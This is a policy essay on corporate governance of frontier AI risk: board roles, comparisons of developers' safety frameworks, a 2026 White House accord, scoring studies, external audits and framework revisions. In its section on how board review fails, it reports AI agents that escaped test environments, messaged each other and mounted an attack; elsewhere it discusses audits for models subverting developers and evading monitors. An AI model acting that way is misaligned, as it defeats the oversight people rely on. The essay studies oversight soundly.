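Anthropic designed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, to elect a majority of its board. Version 3.2 (April 2026) let the Trust request outside reviews of the company's Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, and required regular briefings for the Trust. Trustees who suspect that a risk estimate is too low can therefore have an outsider check it, without relying on the team that produced it.

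The Trust's strongest power, choosing directors, is slow. The Trust could replace directors who ignore a danger, but probably not in the week before a launch. It can also comment publicly, as it does at the end of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). A yearly commentary can't stop a release, but trustees who have to sign one may be less willing to stay silent about a serious disagreement.

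Version 3.4 also includes a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic thinks that once AI can automate research, developers will probably need controls that stop even the chief executive from getting round the rules on internal use. Employees can't easily enforce these controls against the person who runs the company, so the board would have to.

### Five other developers

The other frameworks mostly keep the decision within management. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 (February 2025) left it to internal governance bodies such as its AGI Safety Council, which had to judge the safety case adequate before general release. At Meta, senior leaders decide after specialists have reviewed the residual risk. Microsoft gives the decision to the executives responsible for AI governance, but the company's ordinary internal audit and board oversight also cover the framework, so all three lines have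 a role.

G42's Frontier AI Governance Board is a committee of the company's executives, including the general counsel, so it isn't an oversight body despite its name. Naver is the exception, since one of its working groups escalates issues to the board or its risk management committee, which makes the final decision.

In the table, a dash means that the framework doesn't clearly give the job to anyone.

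| Developer and version | Recommends | Decides on a release | Is informed | Can veto or reverse | Approves the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025 and May 2026 frameworks, with the 2025 restructuring) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Safety and Security Committee | The committee and the board | Leadership |
| Anthropic (version 2.2, May 2025) | Staff, in written reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust, before the company goes ahead | Board, under its general powers | Board, after consulting the Trust |
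| Google DeepMind (version 2.0, February 2025) | Staff, in a safety case | Internal governance body | — | The same body | — |
| Meta (February 2025) | Research and product teams, with specialist reviewers | Senior leaders | — | The same leaders | — |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | Staff, in a written case | Executives responsible for AI governance | Board, through ordinary oversight | The same executives | Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes |
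| G42 (February 2025) | Staff | Committee of executives | — | The same committee | Executives |
| Naver (June 2024) | Working group on risk | Board or its risk committee | — | The board or its risk committee | — |

Almost any board can overrule its executives, whatever the framework says, but a board with no assigned role may not learn of a decision it would want to overrule. A company that follows Naver's model still has to give its directors enough technical help to make the decision themselves.

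### Approving the criteria, approving a release, or hearing afterwards

Directors are best placed to approve the criteria. How much risk to accept is largely a question of values, so it takes less technical knowledge than judging whether a particular filter works. The board can also take a month to decide, because the decision doesn't hold up a finished product. But management still applies the criteria, so a board could approve a strict limit and never learn that the risk team had changed how it estimates risk.

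Requiring the board to approve each release gives directors a chance to prevent harm, which matters most when nobody can undo the release. It is also slow, and part-time directors may struggle to follow a dispute about test scores. If a developer makes 12 releases a year and each review takes five working days, reviewing all of them adds 60 working days of waiting. If only two of the models are in an upper tier, reviewing just those adds ten.

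Directors who voted to approve a release share the blame if it goes wrong, so they may be less eager to investigate. The board can reduce this problem by asking people who took no part in the decision to investigate any incident. Executives may also relax their own checks because the board will review the release later.

Informing the board after a release is the fastest arrangement and works well for small updates. It also lets directors notice a pattern, such as four releases in a row that only just met the limit. But for a serious release, it offers no protection until the next release.

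A board could therefore approve all criteria and the few releases that could do severe or irreversible harm, and receive a monthly list of the other releases. If only models that management rates as Critical go to the board, management can avoid board review by choosing a lower rating. A safer rule would send a release to the board if the model reaches a test score fixed in advance, or if the company finds that it can't rule out the top tier.

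Pausing a training run should require less approval than restarting one. The head of safety ought to be able to pause a run at any hour without asking a director, whereas a restart can usually wait for a meeting. Under such a rule, OpenAI's committee would have had to agree before the company restarted its largest training run in August 2026.

### A review that directors can use

The papers should reach directors at least five working days before the meeting, and before anybody has announced a launch date. They need to be short enough to read, with the full reports attached. A sensible set would be:

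- the decision that management wants, and the alternatives it rejected
- the approved criterion next to the model's estimated residual risk, including the range and the safety margin
- results of attacks on the safeguards, with the failures described first
- a memo from a team whose job was to argue against release
- findings from outside testers, in their own words
- incidents and near misses since the last review, and the total risk from all the company's models

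The opposing memo is probably the most valuable item and the easiest to leave out. Anthropic's Risk Reports and OpenAI's Safeguards Reports would cover much of the rest.

Good questions are ones that a director with no technical training can ask and that management can't answer with a reassurance:

- Which test result would have made you recommend against this release?
- Who in the company disagrees, and can we talk to them alone?
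- Which training runs, tests and internal uses do the monitors not cover?
- If the safeguard you rely on most turned out to be half as good, would the model still be within the limit?
- What have you changed in the tests or the criteria since the last model, and would this one have passed under the old version?
- How long would it take to withdraw the model, and when did you last practise?

The minutes should record the answers, the reasons for the decision, any dissent and the conditions that would reopen it. An invented example, for a model with a cyber risk limit of 5 in 1,000,000 a year, is: "The committee approved access for 200 vetted customers until 31 March. The best estimate of the risk is 3 in 1,000,000 a year, with a range of 1 to 9. One member dissented because the upper end of the range is above the limit. Management must return to the committee if the monitors miss more than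 one staged attack in 20."

Company lawyers may prefer thinner minutes because a court could later read them, and that possibility can make directors less frank. But Blue Bell's directors were in legal trouble partly because their minutes recorded so little, and a committee can't later check whether management met a condition if nobody wrote it down.

The board should reserve a few powers that management can't exercise alone:

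- approving and changing the criteria, including any use of a clause that relaxes safeguards because of a competitor
- approving a release or a restart in the top tier, or when the company can't rule that tier out
- choosing outside reviewers, and hiring its own experts at the company's expense
- appointing and dismissing the head of internal audit, and agreeing to the dismissal of the head of safety

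The board protects its sources of information by controlling dismissals. A head of safety whom the chief executive can dismiss may hesitate to send the directors an alarming memo. The board's power to hire experts also matters, because directors who can't test a claim themselves would otherwise have to take management's word.

### How board review fails

The most common failure is probably that bad news doesn't reach the board. The weeks before the Hugging Face attack show how this can happen, though nobody outside OpenAI knows what its committee was told. Agents in separate test environments had been exchanging messages since 12 May 2026. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. The attack followed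 that weekend, and according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

Each decision may have looked too small for a board at the time, so a board needs written rules on what staff must report. For example, staff might have to tell the committee within 48 hours about any model that leaves its test environment, whether or not it does damage. Under that rule, directors would have heard about the problem before the attack if staff had recognised the escape. Some staff noticed the messages in May but didn't understand their significance, a problem that reporting rules can't fix.

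A board can spot this failure when it learns of incidents from journalists, or when its papers never contain an unresolved problem. Channels that bypass managers offer some protection. OpenAI's employees may request a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and in early 2026 Anthropic expanded its channels for reporting breaches of its policy. Such channels help most if serious reports go straight to a director.

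A board can also become a rubber stamp. Conditions and delays are better evidence of whether it has than its approval rate, because a board could approve everything if management fixes problems before the meeting. If three years of minutes contain no added safeguard, postponed decision or request for another test, the directors almost certainly aren't reviewing anything. By that measure, Kolter's account of OpenAI's committee is mildly encouraging.

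Well-meaning directors also struggle to oversee a company when they lack time and staff. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although the committee consists of part-time board members. OpenAI may provide help that it hasn't disclosed. A committee member with a question about a safeguard should be able to ask someone other than its designers.

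Overlapping membership and commercial ties can weaken a board's independence. When Not For Private Gain published its report in September, every member of OpenAI's nonprofit board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the nonprofit's directors were largely supervising themselves. Two directors who had recently joined both boards ran companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The restructuring agreements required that, within a year, a second director sit only on the nonprofit's board.

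Later that month, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the safety committee. He had worked at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's body for testing AI, and joined the company's board only as a non-voting observer. His appointment appears to meet the requirement and adds technical expertise, but most directors still serve on both boards.

Even an independent board with clear legal powers may be unable to use them. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The dispute wasn't about a particular release, but it showed later directors that a decision staff and investors reject may be reversed within days. Smaller powers, such as delaying one model until the company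 repeats a test, are easier to use and therefore more credible.

Finally, directors may review a release carefully but have no set limit to compare its risk with. If the criterion is only that risk must be "acceptable", the meeting becomes a discussion of how confident everyone feels. Signs of this failure include minutes that record a decision but no limit, and similar models that were treated differently for reasons nobody can reconstruct.

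### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". The text fits on one page, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

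The companies agreed to four layers of control:

- They monitor their models during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent them from hacking or otherwise gaining access they shouldn't have.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and fixes what doesn't.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- An independent board committee oversees the controls, receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

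This is close to the three lines model, with an outside auditor in place of internal audit. It could be a real change for a company whose directors had no role in its safety framework, because the auditor's findings would reach the board without passing through management.

The accord is much weaker on what the committee should measure the controls against. It covers whether controls work as intended, but a control can work as intended while the company accepts far too much risk. An auditor might confirm that a filter blocks 90% of attacks, as designed, when the model needs one that blocks 99%. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord also sets no single testing method and names no common auditor. The companies are to meet regularly and develop standards themselves.

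Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the arrangement for auditors a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would benefit from stricter rules on who may provide it. Her question is still fair, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor, and helps write the standard, can look for a lenient auditor.

The committee's independence may also vary. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can replace directors. Members of a committee there could meet any ordinary definition of independence and still know that they serve only as long as he wants them to.

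Some signatories were already doing part of what the accord describes. OpenAI has had a safety committee since 2024, and Anthropic adopted outside review of its Risk Reports months before the signing, so neither is evidence that the accord changed anything. Better evidence would be a newly appointed auditor, a published charter for a new committee, or a problem that an auditor found and a board made the company fix.

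The clearest public step since the signing was Trump's announcement on 4 October of a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring, the Force is due to publish a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by around the start of February 2027. It will consult AI companies, among others, but coordinating policy is different from checking whether six companies have set up the committees they promised.

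## Auditing a framework and revising its criteria

An auditor can hold a company only to what it has written down. If a company promises "appropriate" testing in its safety framework, almost any testing complies. The value of an audit therefore depends on how much the framework commits the company to.

### What twelve frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, tried to measure this by scoring twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. A framework gets 0% for a practice it doesn't mention, 50% for one it covers moderately well and 100% if the coverage could hardly be better. Saying that the company "may" do something earns less than saying that it will. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance.

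Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42 scored 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, xAI and Nvidia 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%.

Low marks are unsurprising, since the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. A fairer comparison is with what AI companies already promise. A company that adopted the best provision from the twelve companies for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

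| Area | Median | Highest company | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |

The best governance provisions are spread across different companies. OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, Naver 90% for giving its board the final decision, G42 90% for annual external audits and Nvidia 75% for habits such as regular safety drills. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in any detail. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored 0% on internal audit.

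Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance scores are low because companies haven't adopted practices that already exist. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers, board risk committees and internal auditors. For risk analysis, they think mature methods may not exist yet, since even the best provisions combined score only 39%.

If they are right, a company could improve fastest in governance. A company with the median score in all four areas would average 18.5%. If it copied the best governance provisions and changed nothing else, it would reach about 32%, almost level with OpenAI. But some of those provisions may be easier to write than to follow. Companies outside the five leading developers have the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria, and they may face less pressure to carry out what they publish.

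Companies could raise some of their low scores on risk analysis without new methods. Almost every company scored 0% on seeking outside guidance about its risk tolerance and on justifying departures from industry norms, neither of which requires new science.

Meta scored highest on risk tolerance as a whole, at 22%. It describes the outcomes it wants to prevent for each type of risk, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI gave figures for harm from misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but set no tolerance for loss of control. Google DeepMind called its thresholds for misaligned models illustrative and attached no "explicit risk acceptance criteria" to them.

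### What the scores leave out

The scores measure a company's written framework, and the company's conduct can be better or worse. For example, xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. The scores also give credit for having a process regardless of its quality, so a company can score well for defining a capability threshold even if it sets the threshold far too high.

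Scoring takes judgement too. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, raising the score on one from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 points to a company's total. Three borderline decisions could therefore reverse the order of Meta and Google DeepMind, which are one point apart, but not the order of Anthropic and Cohere. Stelling and colleagues publish the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so readers who disagree with one can at least see where they disagree.

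SaferAI also built the benchmark. Its criteria come from the framework by Campos and colleagues, which three of the study's six authors helped write, so a company that manages risk soundly in some other way would lose marks. SaferAI also contributed to G42's framework, which came third. The study discloses this, but G42's scores deserve an independent check. Some results are already out of date, since Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

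The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, publishes an AI Safety Index that covers more of what companies do but examines frameworks in less depth. The index has 33 indicators across six domains and rates Google DeepMind above Meta, the reverse of SaferAI's order. Another rating, AI Lab Watch, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

The rankings differ mainly because the broader ratings include evidence such as safety research and model cards, whereas SaferAI rates only the framework. Meta's framework is more explicit about how threats could unfold and about monitoring after release. Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". So Meta may have made slightly firmer promises while Google DeepMind did more safety work.

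Audit results also depend on which companies are included. The Future of Life Institute covered eight companies in its evidence on risk tolerance and found no public framework for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai. SaferAI scored only companies that had published a framework, so its ranking, in which Cohere came last, leaves out companies that had published none.

Reviewers can also read the same company's commitments differently. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta's framework (version 1.1, July 2025) does not pair its thresholds with measures of how well safeguards must work. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 75% for security targets that rise with a model's ability, such as limiting access to a critical model to a few experts. But they gave it only 10% for its targets on misuse, so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears.

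SaferAI's scores are more useful for judging what outsiders can hold a company to, while the institute's index is more useful for comparing companies more generally. Both depend largely on what companies disclose, so neither can replace an auditor with access to the company.

### Auditing the procedure and auditing the risk

An auditor hired by the sports club could check whether the safety officer followed the procedure and measured 100 metres before every display. Alternatively, the auditor could assess the risk itself and ask whether 100 metres is far enough.

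The firmest commitments to external audits in the twelve frameworks concern procedure. G42 commits to annual external audits of its compliance with its framework. In version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review can reveal a skipped test or a missing approval, but not that a threshold is too high, because a company that follows a bad threshold is still complying with its framework.

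To audit whether the risk is acceptable, an auditor has to repeat some of the tests, attack the safeguards, estimate the residual risk and compare it with the company's criterion. The last step is often impossible because the company has stated no limit. Suppose the auditor estimates that a model adds between 1 and 9 in 1,000,000 to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack. Without a stated limit, she can only report the estimate or judge it against a limit she wasn't asked to set.

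OpenAI has moved towards auditing substance. In September 2026 it published principles for outside audits, summarised in a Russian news article, *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей* (2026). Independent organisations would examine four areas:

- safety cases for training, testing, internal use and release, including whether the evidence supports OpenAI's claims and whether its training methods encourage deception or sabotage
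- the most important safeguards, which testers would attack under realistic conditions with partial knowledge of how they work
- tests of dangerous capabilities and of misalignment
- serious incidents, such as the Hugging Face breach

These audits aren't tied to particular releases, so auditors have time to investigate in depth, but a finding may arrive after a model has reached customers. OpenAI and the auditor would agree on the scope and register the safety claims beforehand. This would make it harder for the company to reinterpret a claim after a bad result, but it would also give the company some control over how difficult the audit is, since a modest claim is easier to support than an ambitious one.

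The first audits of this kind have begun. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. Apollo has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

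Apollo's terms compare well with what the frameworks promised, since none of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues scored committed to letting outside evaluators report without interference. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. The terms for staff interviews are stricter, and Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

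thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of a pledge that Sam Altman made in September, when he promised to match Anthropic's offer of embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. The objection is fair, because the assessors receive only the materials that OpenAI considers each evaluation to need. Even with complete access, though, an auditor who confirmed all four claims would not have settled how much risk OpenAI should accept. The claims are about whether models misbehave undetected, and a model can be perfectly obedient while helping a customer break into a hospital.

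### Why developers want room to revise

Auditors need criteria that stay fixed long enough to check, but clause 6.3.4 of ISO 31000 describes criteria as dynamic and advises organisations to review them continually and amend them if necessary. The sports club, for example, should change its 75-millimetre rule if a new type of shell throws debris twice as far.

Developers have a stronger case than most for this freedom to revise their criteria, because they write thresholds for abilities that no model yet has, using tests that may turn out to measure something else. OpenAI's experience with Astra shows that an old rule can also be too weak. In August 2026, OpenAI found that it needed stricter isolation and wider monitoring during training, and said the problem called for an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Strictly following the April 2025 framework would not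 have produced those measures.

Rigid promises may also distort risk assessment, because staff have a reason to rate a danger as moderate if a high rating would force the company to stop work. A fixed rule can put a careful developer at a disadvantage when competitors carry on with weaker safeguards, a concern that Stelling and colleagues attribute to the Frontier Model Forum.

Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks work better as documents through which companies learn to manage unfamiliar risks than as sets of promises to regulators, investors and the public. Loose wording may be appropriate while a company is learning, but it leaves people who treat the framework as a set of promises with little to check.

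Specific commitments make a framework easier to audit and still leave room to revise it. A company that writes "we will test every model's safeguards with outside experts" can later amend the sentence and explain why. It has about as much freedom as a company that writes "we may test", but outsiders can see when it uses that freedom. Uncertainty is therefore a good reason to allow amendments, but a much weaker reason to avoid commitments altogether.

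### xAI and Google DeepMind in 2025

xAI was one of two companies that changed their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them. It published a draft in February 2025 and a final version in August. In the draft, xAI committed to having outside experts attack its safeguards. In the final version, it dropped this commitment and said only that it "may" give outside experts unredacted versions of its publications. It also replaced a promise to immediately notify law enforcement with a statement that it "may" notify them.

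The more serious change was to the capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, the draft included specific thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July, exceeded them on cyber tests. xAI removed them from the final version, published a month later. The company had not formally adopted the draft, and it may have had a technical reason to think those thresholds were wrong. But a company that removes a threshold just after its own model has crossed it needs to explain why, and xAI gave no clear justification with the change.

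The August version of xAI's framework does set numerical thresholds. The Future of Life Institute notes that a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. Auditors can easily check these thresholds but learn little about risk from them, because xAI doesn't tie them to any threat scenario or particular safeguard.

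Google DeepMind's move from version 2.0 to version 3.0 in September 2025 was more mixed. It introduced an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation and set separate levels for models that speed up AI research and models that automate it fully. Much of the wording became less exact, however:

| Subject | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up AI research | For example, twice the 2020–2024 rate of progress | "Substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
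| Cyber attacks | Two thresholds with quantitative benchmarks | One shared definition |
| Monitoring after release | Named sources, including misuse incidents and continued testing | "Post-market monitoring" |
| Safety cases | The company "will" update them | The company "may" update them if it considers this necessary |
| Governance | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |

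The wording on AI research, for example, became less precise. Version 2.0 gave a number and a fixed period for comparison. Under version 3.0, people can disagree about whether a doubling is "substantial", and the historical rate used for comparison rises as it comes to include the faster years. If the pace of progress doubled in 2026 and again in 2028, someone could compare 2028 with 2026 and report one doubling, although the pace would be four times the original.

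Some of this vagueness may have good reasons. Google DeepMind also replaced references to particular biological and chemical abilities with "uplift in reference scenarios", and a company might reasonably avoid telling attackers which abilities worry it most. That can't explain the removal of three committees' names. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may simplify its public text while its internal practice stays the same or improves, but outsiders can't tell whether this has happened if the company doesn't publish its reasons.

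### Anthropic's pause commitment

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy (February 2026) removed the commitment to pause unilaterally if safeguards were inadequate. This appears to be a bigger retreat than any change xAI or Google DeepMind made, since a promise to stop demands more of a developer than any other. Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic's extensive public reasoning with the unexplained changes at the other two companies.

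One argument for the change is that overly rigid commitments distort risk assessment. Another is that a pause by one developer does little for safety if others continue. The second argument depends on how close the competitors are. A developer with a long lead could pause for two months and still be ahead, so a company could have retained a commitment to pause if it had such a lead.

If the argument about distortion is right, and the old promise to stop work discouraged Anthropic from admitting to danger, its reports should have become franker since it dropped the promise. There is some sign of this in the August 2026 Risk Report, where Anthropic rates itself only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from severe hidden misalignment. Anthropic might not have published that rating if doing so had required it to stop work. But nothing in the policy now obliges it to stop when it publishes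 such a rating.

Anthropic has kept revising its policy, which had reached version 3.4 by July. The Risk Report lists the policy changes since the previous report, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, and new rules on redaction and review. This saves readers from comparing two long documents line by line.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* page keeps the original wording of goals that the company has completed or meaningfully changed. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for getting past its chemical and biological filters that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. It recorded the goal as completed on 6 October and removed it from the current list on 19 October. Anthropic judged for itself whether it had met the goal, but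 readers can compare the result with the original wording.

### OpenAI's two rewrites

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the April revision as a set of targeted improvements. The revision did improve the framework in some respects, by adding Safeguards Reports and publishing the criteria for choosing which risks to track.

Persuasion no longer met the criteria, so OpenAI moved it out of the framework, planning to handle it through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi found the reasoning unconvincing. The framework's first version had a Critical threshold for content that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests, which sounds severe by most standards. He accepted that society has to deal with much of the problem but argued that this doesn't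 excuse the company from tracking it.

Thirteen months later, OpenAI (2026) covered harmful manipulation in its separate governance framework, as the EU Code requires. Someone who read only the Preparedness Framework would think OpenAI had stopped assessing manipulation.

Another loss, which attracted less attention, concerns the search for unknown risks. Stelling and colleagues note that OpenAI's first framework had a "dedicated workstream" for finding new categories of risk and acknowledged that its list was almost certainly incomplete. When they scored the 2025 frameworks, nine of the twelve companies got 0% for looking for unknown risks and none got more than 10%. This change is hard to count as learning, because OpenAI had not found in the meantime that its list was complete.

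The rewrite announced in August 2026 has a clearer reason. Axios reported that models were reaching thresholds that OpenAI had largely imagined in 2023. OpenAI has since described parts of a new approach. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper calls full safety cases an aspiration and says OpenAI is working on a framework to codify the practice. On 18 November, OpenAI also advocated training frontier models without live internet access.

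OpenAI does not appear to have published the new Preparedness Framework itself by late November 2026, so its current rules have been spread across blog posts for more than three months, while the official text is still the April 2025 version. An auditor checking compliance with that text would miss the stricter measures. OpenAI also wouldn't have to amend the framework to drop a measure that exists only in a blog post.

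It is also unclear whether OpenAI still has a team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July, which OpenAI disputes.

### Telling learning from weakening

A revision that relaxes a rule isn't necessarily a bad one, and a stricter rule may be stricter only on paper. Outsiders could usually tell the difference if a company followed five rules whenever it changed a threshold, a required safeguard or the people who decide:

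1. Publish a change log with the old and new wording side by side, including anything deleted.
2. Give a reason for each change, with evidence that somebody else could check.
3. Have the oversight body approve the change before it takes effect.
4. Make no change that applies to a model awaiting release.
5. Assess the last model under both versions and publish both results.

If a company revises its framework while a model is in final testing, it is enough to judge that model under the old version or whichever version is stricter. OpenAI did roughly this with Astra in September 2026, when it applied its existing framework although it had already announced a rewrite. Banning all changes while any release is pending would hardly work for a company that releases something every few weeks.

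Testing old models under both versions is the most revealing of the five. Suppose a developer requires safeguards that stop 90% of attackers for any model that completes at least five of the ten stages in a simulated attack. It now proposes to raise the standard to 95% and the threshold to seven stages. Its last three models would fare as follows:

| Model | Stages completed | Safeguards under the old version | Safeguards under the new version |
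|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | None required | None required |
| B | 6 | Must stop 90% | None required |
| C | 8 | Must stop 90% | Must stop 95% |

The developer could truthfully announce that it had raised its safeguard standard without mentioning that, as the table shows, it would also have released model B without any required safeguards.

How to judge the change then depends on the stated reason for it. The developer may have found that its simulated network lacked the alarms of a real hospital, and that model B completed only three stages once engineers added them. In that case the developer has learned something, and another laboratory could repeat the experiment. If the developer made the change because customers disliked the filters, it has decided to accept more risk. It may be entitled to do so, but it should say that it is accepting more risk.

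The method would have caught xAI's revision, since Grok 4 exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds and the final version had none. It works less well when the new criteria are vague, because assessors may disagree about the result, though that disagreement is a sign that the revision made the framework harder to apply. The method also misses changes to rules that no past model has triggered, such as a pause commitment. A company can test those with a hypothetical model, for example one that has reached the highest tier while its safeguards are six months from ready. Anthropic would have had to pause in that case under its old policy but could continue under its current one.

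A company should compare each new version of its framework with both the first version and the one it replaces, because five small relaxations can add up to a large one. Similarly, if each of five successive releases is 10% riskier than the last, the total increase in risk is 61%.

The procedure takes time, which is a problem when a danger is new. Management should therefore be able to tighten a rule at once and seek approval afterwards, as OpenAI needed to do in August, but should complete all five steps before relaxing one. A revision that tightens one rule and relaxes another, like the one in the table, should count as a relaxation. Otherwise a company could avoid the wait by pairing each relaxation with a minor tightening.

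## Deciding who sets the criteria and who enforces them

A developer that writes its own criterion, applies it to its own model and checks its own work can pass every time. Change logs and board votes make this harder, but the company can also stop publishing the change log. It therefore matters who does each part of the work. For the sports club's fireworks, there are four parts:

- Setting the level means deciding that one chance in 1,000 a year of a serious injury is the most anyone should accept.
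- Applying it means working out that the crowd has to stand 100 metres back at this display, and deciding whether the show goes ahead.
- Verifying the application means measuring the distance and checking the arithmetic.
- Enforcing it means stopping the display or fining the club.

So far the club has set the acceptable level of risk, checked its own compliance, enforced the limit and run the display. The town council could set the level, send an inspector and issue fines, while the club still runs the display. Similarly, someone can think that AI developers should test their own models without thinking that they should decide how many deaths to risk.

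### Who does what in aviation and in AI

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, sets the limit at about one catastrophic failure of each type per billion flight-hours. The manufacturer analyses its own design against that limit. The FAA checks the analysis and can refuse to certify the aircraft, or can ground it later.

| Role | Large aircraft in the US | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the level | FAA | Developer |
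| Applying it | Manufacturer | Developer |
| Verifying the application | FAA, partly through the manufacturer's own employees | Developer's staff and outside testers it invites; in the EU, the European Commission can also examine a model |
| Enforcing it | FAA | Developer's leaders and board; governments, where a law applies |

The arrangement in the third row of the aviation column has caused trouble. The FAA has too few engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. It did this with Boeing's 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that Boeing had made dangerous assumptions about a flight control system and that the FAA had delegated too much of its oversight to the company. The problem lay in enforcing the accepted level of risk,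 not in the level itself. Boeing misjudged whether its design met the level, and too few independent people were in a position to notice.

AI developers could therefore still release dangerous models under a strict government limit if their own employees were the only people who checked whether the models met it.

### Seven candidates

The ratings below are rough judgements, and a well-run body could do better than its row suggests.

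| Candidate | Knowledge | Legitimacy | Conflict of interest | Speed | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Best on its own models, weaker on attackers | Low, since the people at risk didn't choose it | Severe | Hours or days | Over its own models only |
| Industry body | Pools its members' experience | Low | Severe, though less tied to one launch | Months | Can expel a member |
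| Standards body | Good on methods | Moderate | Companies employ many of the people who write standards | Years | None, unless a law or contract requires the standard |
| Independent verifier | Good on testing | Low for setting a level, higher for checking one | Depends on who pays | Weeks | Can publish or refuse to sign |
| National regulator | Better on attackers, weaker on models | High in a democracy | May want the industry to grow, or fear blame | Months or years | Strong within its borders |
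| International body | Depends on what governments share | Potentially the widest | Rival national interests | Years | Weak |
| Public panel | Good on what people will accept, weak on technology | High, if it is representative | Low | Months | None |

The main argument for dividing the roles is that no candidate does well in every column. A public panel would be poorly equipped to attack a model's safeguards, and a testing firm has no special right to decide how much danger other people should face.

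Industry bodies can oversee their members better than their conflict of interest suggests. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and rates them. Operators had a strong reason to want honest ratings, because another accident at any plant could have closed them all. AI developers may come to want honest ratings of one another for the same reason. But the institute doesn't decide how much radiation risk the public should bear, and it works alongside a government regulator that can shut a plant.

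An international body would suit a risk that crosses borders, since a model built in California can help someone attack a hospital in Kenya. Aviation is a precedent. The International Civil Aviation Organization writes minimum standards, and national authorities enforce them. That arrangement depends on governments wanting one another's airliners to be safe because their own citizens fly on them. A government that sees AI as a race has more reason to be lenient with its own companies.

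### The case for developers

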